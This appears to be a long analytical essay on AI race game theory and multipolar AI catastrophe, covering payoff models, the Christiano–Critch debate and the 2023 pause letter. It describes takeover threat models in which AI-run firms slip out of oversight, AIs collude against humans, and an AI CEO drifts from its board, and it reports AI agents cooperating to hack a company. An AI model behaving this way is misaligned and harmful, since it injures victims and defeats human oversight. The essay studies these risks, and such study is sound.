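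Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is that they can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble on safety in this case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The three researchers were surprised to find that disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. In the last row, teams without this information take full precautions because a small cut in safety would rarely change who wins. If a team learns that a rival is close behind, a small cut may be enough to decide the race.

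The model leaves out the option of waiting, since somebody always builds the AI. It also can't represent a disaster far worse than losing. When enmity is at its maximum, a team gets 0 whether it loses the race or a disaster happens.

### One race, four games

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. The payoff is 1 for winning, 0 for losing, and −D for each developer if there is a disaster. If both race, the probability of disaster is 0.3, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one races, the probability of disaster is 0.1, and otherwise that developer wins. If both hold back, they can build AI later and more safely, and each gets a payoff of S.

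When both developers race, each expects a payoff of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3D, or 0.35 − 0.3D. When only one races, it expects 0.9 − 0.1D, and its rival, which holds back, expects −0.1D.

With D = 1 and S = 0.6, this is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.6 | A gets −0.1, B gets 0.8 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.8, B gets −0.1 | A gets 0.05, B gets 0.05 |

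Someone has to enforce restraint, as with the two developers who cut their testing, and a fine of more than 0.2 would be enough to deter racing.

Raising S to 0.9, perhaps because careful development turns out to be more profitable, makes it a stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0.9, B gets 0.9 | A gets −0.1, B gets 0.8 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.8, B gets −0.1 | A gets 0.05, B gets 0.05 |

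Each developer would now race only if it expected the other to. They need assurance, for example from inspectors who can confirm that both have stopped, and neither gains by cheating once they believe the inspectors.

If disaster is twice as bad, so that D = 2, and S is back at 0.6, they are playing chicken, a game named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve:

| | B holds back | B races |
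|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.6 | A gets −0.2, B gets 0.7 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.7, B gets −0.2 | A gets −0.25, B gets −0.25 |

Each developer wants to race if the other will hold back, but both do worst if both race. A developer can gain by publicly committing to race, since a sensible rival will then hold back. If both commit, they are stuck with the worst outcome. A fine of more than 0.1 for racing would make both hold back. Without one, the urgent task is to settle which developer goes ahead and what the other gets in return, so that the second doesn't join the race.

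With D = 2 and S = 0.9, the conflict disappears:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0.9, B gets 0.9 | A gets −0.2, B gets 0.7 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.7, B gets −0.2 | A gets −0.25, B gets −0.25 |

When holding back is better for each developer whatever its rival does, neither needs a treaty or even a promise, as long as both know the payoffs. A developer that races in this game has misjudged the danger, and the remedy is good evidence about how large the danger is.

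*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In the illustration, a single race can be any of the three games, depending on D and S. If the rival holds back, a developer does better by racing when 0.9 − 0.1D is more than S. If the rival races, the developer does better by racing when D is less than 1.75.

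### When winning may kill the winner

Katja Grace thought that people worried about AI had accepted the race too easily. Alexander himself had listed reasons not to try to slow AI down, beginning with the danger of losing an arms race. Grace (2022) replied in *Let's think about slowing down AI* by comparing three games.

In her ordinary arms race, a side spends 1 unit to build weapons, and whichever side has more weapons takes 10 units from the other. Building is always better for each side, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In her "suicide race", everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds. Neither side then has a reason to build, even if the other does, because building would only add to its own losses.

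Her third game lies between them, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. A player that builds alone loses 1 for building and has an even chance of losing or gaining 10, so it expects −1. Not building would give it 0. But if the other side builds, a player expects −6 from building too and −10 from holding back. Each player should do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.

With Grace's payoffs, the type of game depends on p, the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45%. Building when the other side builds is worth −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from not building only when p is below 90%. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45% and a stag hunt when p is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should build. Grace said that she made the numbers up, and argued only that people can't assume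 the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general threshold. If disaster is D times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of disaster passes 1/(1 + D). The threshold is 50% when D is 1, 10% when D is 9, and 1% when D is 99. How bad it would be to lose does not affect the threshold, because a developer deciding whether to break a joint pause is choosing between the pause and racing alone. It does matter to a developer that expects its rival to race.

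The post's model never produces a game of chicken because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that a second racer doesn't make the winner less careful. In the constructed example, a developer may prefer to give way because a second racer triples the danger.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, supports Grace's argument. In its model, two countries each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and going faster with fewer precautions. Both tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement becomes more stable.

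Tan (2025) replied in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this describes countries that haven't started racing. If a rival is already racing, a developer may face the same danger whatever it does. If the probability of disaster in the illustration is 0.3 whether or not A joins B's race, A expects 0.35 − 0.3D from racing and −0.3D from holding back. The 0.3D term is the same in both cases, so A does better by racing however large D is.

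The arithmetic is right, but Grace disputes the assumption behind it. She thinks a developer can make a rival's AI safer, and she built a model in which this matters more than winning. In the model, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety, and even if its AI works, the rival has a 5% chance of spoiling the result. A developer that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but its research improves the safety of the rival's AI half as much as it would improve the safety of its own.

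The developer should still put everything into safety. A rough calculation that counts all bad outcomes equally shows why. If both race, the winner's AI goes wrong 14% of the time, and the rival wins half of the remaining cases and spoils the outcome in 5% of those, so the total chance of a bad outcome is about 16%. If the developer works only on safety, the rival always wins, but its AI goes wrong only about 7% of the time and the rival spoils the outcome in 5% of the remaining cases, which lowers the total to about 12%.

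Grace's friends objected that the rival might ignore the research, or might have much worse values than she supposed. Either could reverse the result. If the rival spoiled 20% of the successful cases instead of 5%, racing would be the better choice, at about 23% against 26%. Her example refutes the idea that a racing rival always makes racing sensible, but it isn't enough for a particular company to decide what to do. Tan's conclusion best fits a race near its end, when the rival is about to release its system and it is too late to make that system safer.

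In a later post, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responded to the objection that companies say they are racing and plainly are. People can race hard for a prize that isn't worth having, so we can't tell from their behaviour which game they are in.

### How much trust a developer needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make AI companies more willing to cooperate on safety while they went on competing in everything else. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They believed that many companies would prefer to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to take. They listed five factors that help:

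- each company is confident that the others will cooperate;
- joint cooperation is worth a lot;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- a company gains little by taking advantage of the others' cooperation;
- everybody loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

They defined trust as the probability p that a company assigns to the other's cooperation. A company should cooperate if, given p, its expected payoff from cooperating is higher than from defecting. In the stag hunt above, the expected payoff is 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) for holding back and 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better when p is more than 60%. If insurance raised the payoff for holding back alone from −0.1 to 0, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

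No amount of trust gives a developer reason to hold back in the prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken, trusting a rival to hold back is a reason to race. A developer in a game of chicken should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 33% likely to do so, so a company that convinces its rival of its own caution gives the rival a reason to race. Askell and colleagues acknowledged in their notes that trust can have this effect in some games, but they mostly assume in their advice that developers are playing other games. If a disaster would be bad enough to make the race a game of chicken, a programme that only builds trust could do harm.

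"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends correcting mistaken beliefs about AI, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Correcting beliefs may be enough when restraint is already a developer's best choice. Oversight helps most in a stag hunt, and rewards or penalties help most in a prisoner's dilemma.

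The paper also asks why drug companies, which gain a great deal by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. It answers that regulators, courts and customers make a dangerous drug expensive for the company that sells it. It suggests these pressures are weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on other people. Companies can also regulate themselves, but this seems to work best when a government backs it. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better record than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a public regulator can impose penalties.

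Sharing the prize reduces both the gain from racing alone and the loss from holding back alone. If the winner in the prisoner's dilemma above must give the loser a quarter of the prize, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1, or 0.575, less than the 0.6 from joint restraint. Holding back while the rival races is worth 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1, or 0.125, more than the 0.05 each gets when both race.

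In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise would suit a game of chicken, where someone has to give way. But OpenAI would judge the other project's values itself, and could keep racing if it decided they weren't good.

Tan also recommended sharing the prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause to everyone, which is 2D when there are two developers. He granted that no court could collect after an existential disaster, but thought liability would still deter developers beforehand. It would deter them from risking accidents that courts and companies would survive, but they have no reason to fear liability for a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue them.

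### Rivals that can watch and respond

Developers make choices throughout a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk grows with the gap and continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

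If the risk is low enough, the firms can't sustain a joint pause. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into a pattern where the leader stops some distance ahead of safety and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one they follow. Without any government taking part, a firm that would like to race holds back because it knows its rival would respond, like the fish farmers who expect to share a lake next month.

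But firms that care only about profit may accept a high risk of disaster. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and by 10% if they kept pace with safety research. Racing then adds ten percentage points to growth, so in this model, firms that start level with safety research do better by racing together unless the risk of disaster is above about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits the firms would lose in a disaster, and note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would be more willing to keep pace with safety research.

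They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowledge of rivals makes disaster more likely, because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to one another. They can use knowledge of a close rival only to decide when to gamble. Openness should help most while developers still have time to react, and may be dangerous near the end of a close race.

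A developer that has fallen behind has the most to gain from taking a risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states in a race. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the other is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among people playing a race game. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development yielded 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. Each unsafe choice also increased the chance that the player would lose everything at the end.

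Over a whole race, two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each. Two who never did could expect 68 each, before accounting for the risk of losing everything. If that risk was below about 13%, both players were better off always choosing unsafe development. When the risk is that small, the racers have no coordination failure to solve, although other people might still want them to stop. The players also risked only their own points, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

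If rivals respond to what they see, racing can also provoke them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that starts to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China and found that the two would end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

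### One optimist can restart the race

All four tables give both developers the same D, but real developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is. This disagreement is the most serious problem for Grace's argument.

Suppose joint restraint is worth 0.8 to each developer. A cautious developer thinks D is 1.5, so it expects 0.75 from racing alone and prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. An optimist thinks D is 0.5, so it expects 0.85 from racing alone and races. With the optimist racing, the cautious developer expects −0.15 from holding back and −0.1 from racing, so it races too, even though its view of the danger has not changed. By their own estimates, the optimist ends up with 0.2 and the cautious developer with −0.1, when both could have had 0.8.

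The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist. If each has a 10% chance of being one, that likelihood is 10% with a single developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to this problem, because the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everybody. Even if all the developers are careful and honest, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

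Better evidence might bring their estimates closer together, but they may also want different things. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that for an individual, getting advanced AI soon might mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. A person who hopes for that could accept a risk that a government would find unacceptable, even if both agreed on the probability of disaster.

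Inspections can't fix this, because the optimist wants to race even when it is sure that its rival has stopped. A fine of more than 0.25 would stop the optimist without either developer having to change its mind, because 0.25 is the most the optimist can gain by racing in this example. The cautious developer, which expected to gain even less, would then have no reason to race either.

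## Accounts of AI catastrophe with many actors

The race models end when somebody builds a powerful AI or causes a disaster. Since 2019, several researchers have described what could go wrong afterwards, when many AI systems are operating and no single one is to blame. Their accounts resemble Alexander's essay, because competition pushes people out of the economy much as it ended art among the rats on his island. But the researchers may not have taken the idea from him, since economists and biologists had long studied how competition selects winners.

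### What researchers took from the essay

Stuart Armstrong's post *Moloch* appeared on 6 August 2014, a week after "Meditations on Moloch". The research he had in mind had not started, and he joked that it would need a duller name, such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". He already had some reservations about the argument.

Armstrong thought it mattered whether competitors can do without one quality entirely if they have enough of another. Competition will eventually strip the substance from politicians' campaigns if they can win on appearance alone, but the winners will always keep some if voters insist on it. He also thought information could protect people. If Alexander's coffee plantation used its toxic pesticide, Armstrong replied, journalists would have no trouble publicising the story. One reader answered that American food companies had lobbied for laws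 to stop activists from filming farm animals.

Kaj Sotala was planning to turn his essay "Technology will destroy human nature" into a formal paper. After reading "Meditations on Moloch", he considered adding the other restraints on competition that Alexander had listed, and a biologist offered to be his co-author. Together with the forum reader's changed view of the world, this is fairly direct evidence of the essay's influence. Other readers doubted that Alexander had found anything new. One pointed out that the economist Robert Frank had already called much of it a "positional arms race". Another thought that the essay merged several different problems, such as pollution and customers' ignorance.

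Later accounts of AI catastrophe owe less to the essay than readers might expect. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) cites it and reports that his stories reminded more than one of his peers of Moloch. He also writes, incorrectly, that the essay doesn't directly mention AI, though it discusses both Yudkowsky's paper-clip machine and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) don't cite the essay. Critch and Kulveit's group both cite a less famous post by Alexander, "Ascended economy" (2016), about companies that run without people and trade with one another, and its influence on their work is better documented than the essay's.

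The blogger Goedecke claimed in 2026, without offering evidence, that every well-known head of an AI company had read and been influenced by Alexander's blog.

### Christiano's slow failure and Critch's web of firms

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, rejected the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. He thought machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of things that matter more. A news site, for example, can count clicks far more easily than it can tell whether its readers understand the world. He also thought training could produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, like those that competition produces in economies and ecosystems, and that these could come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people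 might eventually be unable to reverse such changes because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would by then be AI systems that didn't want to go back.

Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, told his story about companies. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software firms use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flow and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover the software can do almost all their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

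The most automated companies also negotiate the fastest, and they begin to trade with one another. Together they supply materials, land, buildings and power, and their robots can make almost anything else. Critch calls this group the "production web", and it can run without outside companies. Within a few years, most of its human workers have retired on generous terms.

People benefit at first, because goods are plentiful and cheap, but their prosperity also weakens their defences. Courts judge monopolies largely by whether consumers suffer, and consumers are better off. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they need to track what is happening. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival,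 the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract those companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations take over within about two years and win public support by building free houses. Every version ends the same way because the companies are under the same pressure to produce.

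He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, if one company were shut down or corrected, its rivals would take its place. Although Alexander gave such a process the name of a god, Critch advised readers not to think of it as an agent.

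His story about war has the same structure. Two countries build systems that detect attacks, and each promises to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. Putting officers in charge makes no difference if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

The variants explain Critch's idea well, but they aren't evidence that it is true, because he wrote them all and chose the same ending for each. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he saw a 50% chance that people would gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result. He didn't calculate these estimates from a model.

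### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection because they vary, new ones copy features of old ones, and some spread more widely than others. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make money where the first can't, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects this to favour "selfish" systems, which gain influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, defines selfishness without requiring any intent to harm people, so an AI that leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly even if it doesn't know what a human is. Hendrycks accepts that people could choose to copy only helpful systems, as breeders choose friendly dogs, but he thinks competition will push companies and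 armies towards whatever works best.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI system does what its user asks. They think markets, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these institutions have never been able to run without people.

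In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies have to sell what people want, and people can pay because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers lose that income. Companies that require human approval for every decision lose to companies that don't. Workers and employers expect this and stop investing in skills that may soon be worthless, which makes people even less useful.

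People might live comfortably for a long time on dividends or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford food even though the economy is richer than ever.

Governments depend on people for taxes, and for officials and soldiers who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police could also ignore its citizens, who would find it much harder to rebel.

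Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep such a belief going by themselves. Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early case of culture that spread partly through machines. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models were trained on these texts. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting, though Sydney did little harm.

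In Armstrong's terms, human work has been something that no company or government could do without, and AI would let them replace it entirely.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only move the problem to the state. People would depend on the government for their income, and it would no longer need their taxes. A state with enough power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture could also use that power to control what they believe.

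The comparison with oil states supports this only in part. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. People can evidently keep political rights when the economy no longer depends on their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, Norway still relies on human police and soldiers, and every government so far has needed at least some of its citizens.

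*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts assume AI will keep advancing while people lose power. But AI companies need customers with money, and chip factories need peace and reliable electricity, so mass unemployment or unrest might slow AI down while people still have the power to respond.

### What the later accounts changed

| Account | Who competes | What is lost | What removes the restraint | Remedy |
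|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Almost anyone, from rats to states | Every value that doesn't help to win | Technology in general | A Gardener with power over everything |
| Christiano | People who pursue measurable goals, and later "greedy" patterns in AI systems | Goals that are hard to measure, then control | Training that is very good at reaching measurable goals | AI that does what its users intend |
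| Critch | Companies and countries | Human control, then the means of survival | Software that can run and trade between companies | Less competitive pressure and better bargaining, as well as safer AI |
| Hendrycks | AI systems, and the companies and armies that use them | Honesty, legal limits and human oversight | AI that outperforms people and changes quickly | Safety research, regulation and international cooperation |
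| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, states and ideas | People's economic and political influence | The end of dependence on human work | Limits on AI, stronger democracy and international coordination |

In Alexander's examples, the rats and garment makers who lose out are themselves competing, but many of the losers in the later accounts are not. A retired worker in Critch's story doesn't sacrifice anything for a competitive advantage, and the companies that eventually kill him may be thriving. The coordination failure is among owners, voters and governments.

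Alexander had already sketched how people might stop mattering as customers and voters. The later writers add an explanation of how people who lose economic power could also lose the political power they would need to win it back.

None of the four later accounts calls for a Gardener. Hendrycks comes closest with what he calls an AI Leviathan, an alliance of AI systems and people that would stop any one system from taking over. He warns that it would be useless if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its AI members colluded against humans.

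These writers avoid the dangers of a single ruler, but they don't solve the problem that led Alexander to propose one. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI and others don't, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. A country that held back on AI might give up a large part of its future growth, whereas the Montreal Protocol cost its members fairly little.

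### Would AI that serves its owners let this happen?

Christiano replied to Critch that the production web made sense only if its AI systems were badly misaligned. He argued that a company whose AI worked for its shareholders would automate and invest as fast as any other, but would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure it as to build factories. Long before that, an honest AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading.

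Critch answered that a company could get there by small steps. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that the board approves of its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors, and competition law may prevent the companies from agreeing to stop together.

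Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. A number like 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. The warning is fair if small errors build up and nobody corrects them, so it matters that the boards in his story give up their meetings.

Christiano didn't accept that such an AI was aligned. In his view, alignment research exists to prevent systems that keep their board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants. The disagreement was partly about the word "aligned", but it also affected which research each of them favored. Critch thought that companies would pay for alignment anyway, because they want products that do what they ask, so he wanted new researchers to study how companies and countries could bargain with one another. Christiano thought that work on alignment was still the easiest way to reduce the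 danger.

They also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano imagined an economy where the average participant saves 99% of income and one saves 95%. He estimated that the latter's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his case. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a rich economy, so companies that did it would hardly fall behind. Critch agreed about the long run but thought that ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on.

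Carl Shulman, who had worked on the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, argued that governments could intervene. The United States, its allies and China control much of the world economy and even more of the AI industry, and they already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would learn that they and everybody else were about to die. There would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement, and they would have every reason to want one. Shulman made an exception for a world where AI lets small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone can stop them.

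His argument applies best to a danger that is sudden and obvious. A leader who expects to die if the race continues gains nothing by continuing it, unlike a fish farmer who profits by switching off his filter. Leaders would have less reason to stop gradual disempowerment, because no adviser could tell them when people would lose control, and each step towards it would benefit somebody.

An AI could also be completely loyal to an owner who benefits from those steps. Honest advisers protect the people they work for, but people who own nothing may not have one. Even owners may not be safe for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues want better bargaining tools and AI delegates that speak for ordinary people, so they accept that AI could help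 people coordinate. But they deny that it is enough for each system to do what its designers intend.

Another participant in the discussion worried that leaders might trust advisers who weren't good enough, such as military AI systems that sincerely recommend automatic retaliation because they underestimate the risk of disaster. Shulman replied that if AI were powerful enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons, it should also be able to forecast that risk. But leaders might trust it because it had done well at other tasks.

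### Would AI agents coordinate better than people?

Alexander's way out depended on a single dominant machine. Goedecke argues that AI companies aren't building such a machine, because the hardware that trains a large model can always run thousands of copies of it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has described the future as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Goedecke expects such a country to fall into the same traps as any other, because people fail to cooperate when they have a reason not to, however intelligent they are.

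Goedecke's main evidence is an incident in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to hack another company. One agent wrote, "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit", then reasoned that the group might find a route useful to everyone if somebody had more time. He concludes that these agents don't treat one another's tasks as their own and help only when they expect something in return.

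A single note is weak evidence about AI agents in general, and these agents did cooperate, which left their victim worse off. Hendrycks feared this kind of collusion. AI systems that cooperate well could be more dangerous to people than systems that conflict with each other.

Goedecke sees only two ways for AI to avoid Moloch. Either one agent is far more powerful than all the others, or the copies of a model share an identity and can't imagine having separate goals. He thinks both are unlikely. When models work together today, one usually gives orders to the rest. A model that trusted its copies completely would also be easy to fool, because an outsider could pose as another copy and tell it what it already believed.

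But the herders of Törbel kept their separate interests and escaped their trap with rules and fines. AI agents might be able to do the same. In the 2021 argument over Critch's story, one researcher suggested that uncooperative AI systems would have a reason to rewrite themselves as cooperative ones if they thought others might do so. This would work only if each system could check that the others had really changed. The agents in the OpenAI incident couldn't be sure who was writing to them, because anyone could post on their shared message board, and they came to suspect an impostor among them.

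## Moloch in the 2023 pause debate, and who is held responsible

The companies that build AI agents may find coordination as hard as the agents do. In 2023 some campaigners brought the name Moloch from blogs and forums to much larger audiences and used it to argue for slowing AI down. The name made their case easy to grasp, but critics complained that it left nobody to blame for the race.

### How the idea reached the public

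Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who trained in astrophysics, did much to popularise the idea of Moloch. In August 2022 she discussed it for almost half an hour on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Liv Boeree*. On 16 March 2023 she was the guest on *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology.

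Six days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 30,000 people signed. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" but never mentioned Moloch. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly.

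These conditions make sense for a group in the fish farmers' position. If everyone takes part, nobody can profit by staying out, as Mike did, and verification exposes cheats. But the letter did not specify who the key actors were or who would check on them.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the institute's president, supplied the name Moloch three weeks later in a long interview, Fridman (2023), *Max Tegmark*. The episode's notes link to Alexander's essay. Tegmark said Moloch was tricking people into the race, and that although they could see the trick, "we still have no choice but to fall for it".

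An Effective Altruism Forum summary of a podcast interview also quotes Tegmark as calling the race a "suicide race", which is a different diagnosis from a multipolar trap. In Katja Grace's "suicide race" game, nobody gains by building the weapon, so players who understood the game would stop, whereas players in a multipolar trap carry on even though they understand it.

In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark describes companies driving towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just past the edge. Fog hides the edge, and many drivers think that whoever arrives first will gain enough power to stop the others. If Tegmark is right about the cliff, these drivers are partly mistaken as well as trapped, and better evidence might persuade some of them to slow down.

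Boeree gave a TED talk on the subject that October at a meeting devoted to AI, where she met Topol, who hosted the podcast episode *Liv Boeree*. She started with the filters that improve people's faces in photographs. She explained on another podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), that she had liked a picture of herself until she saw the filtered version. Better-looking pictures attract more followers, so people who want to be influencers all use the filters. None of them then gains much over the others, and many feel worse about their own faces.

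She thought AI companies were in a similar position. In Video Highlight's summary of the talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, a chief executive trusts his own team to build powerful AI safely but worries that a less careful team will finish first if he slows down. So he speeds up and becomes less careful himself, even if he isn't greedy. Every chief executive can reason this way about the others, though they can't all have the most careful team.

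Alexander had personified the system to show how little it resembles a person. Boeree found the personification useful because it gave people "a bad guy with a name and a face" to defeat.

### What the signatories said

In *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the letter's first signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in all, and offered a form to those too busy for an interview. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, including academics, lawyers and chief executives on five continents.

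Almost none of the signatories who responded had signed the pause letter in the hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warned about. They mainly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and all of them thought that AI was moving too fast.

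Several people blamed competition. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI, mentioned market and evolutionary forces, and "incentives toward power" as well as money. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, said the companies feared a winner-take-all contest. He did not think they wanted to destroy the world. He thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop.

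Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, hoped that the letter would make it easier for cautious companies to slow down. A company that slows down by itself may seem to be falling behind, but it can look responsible if a thousand experts have asked it to slow down. He believed that the letter had slowed companies but admitted that nobody could know.

Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence would let researchers or ethicists get in the way. Such a person has a motive other than reluctantly keeping up with rivals, and might race just as hard if they all stopped.

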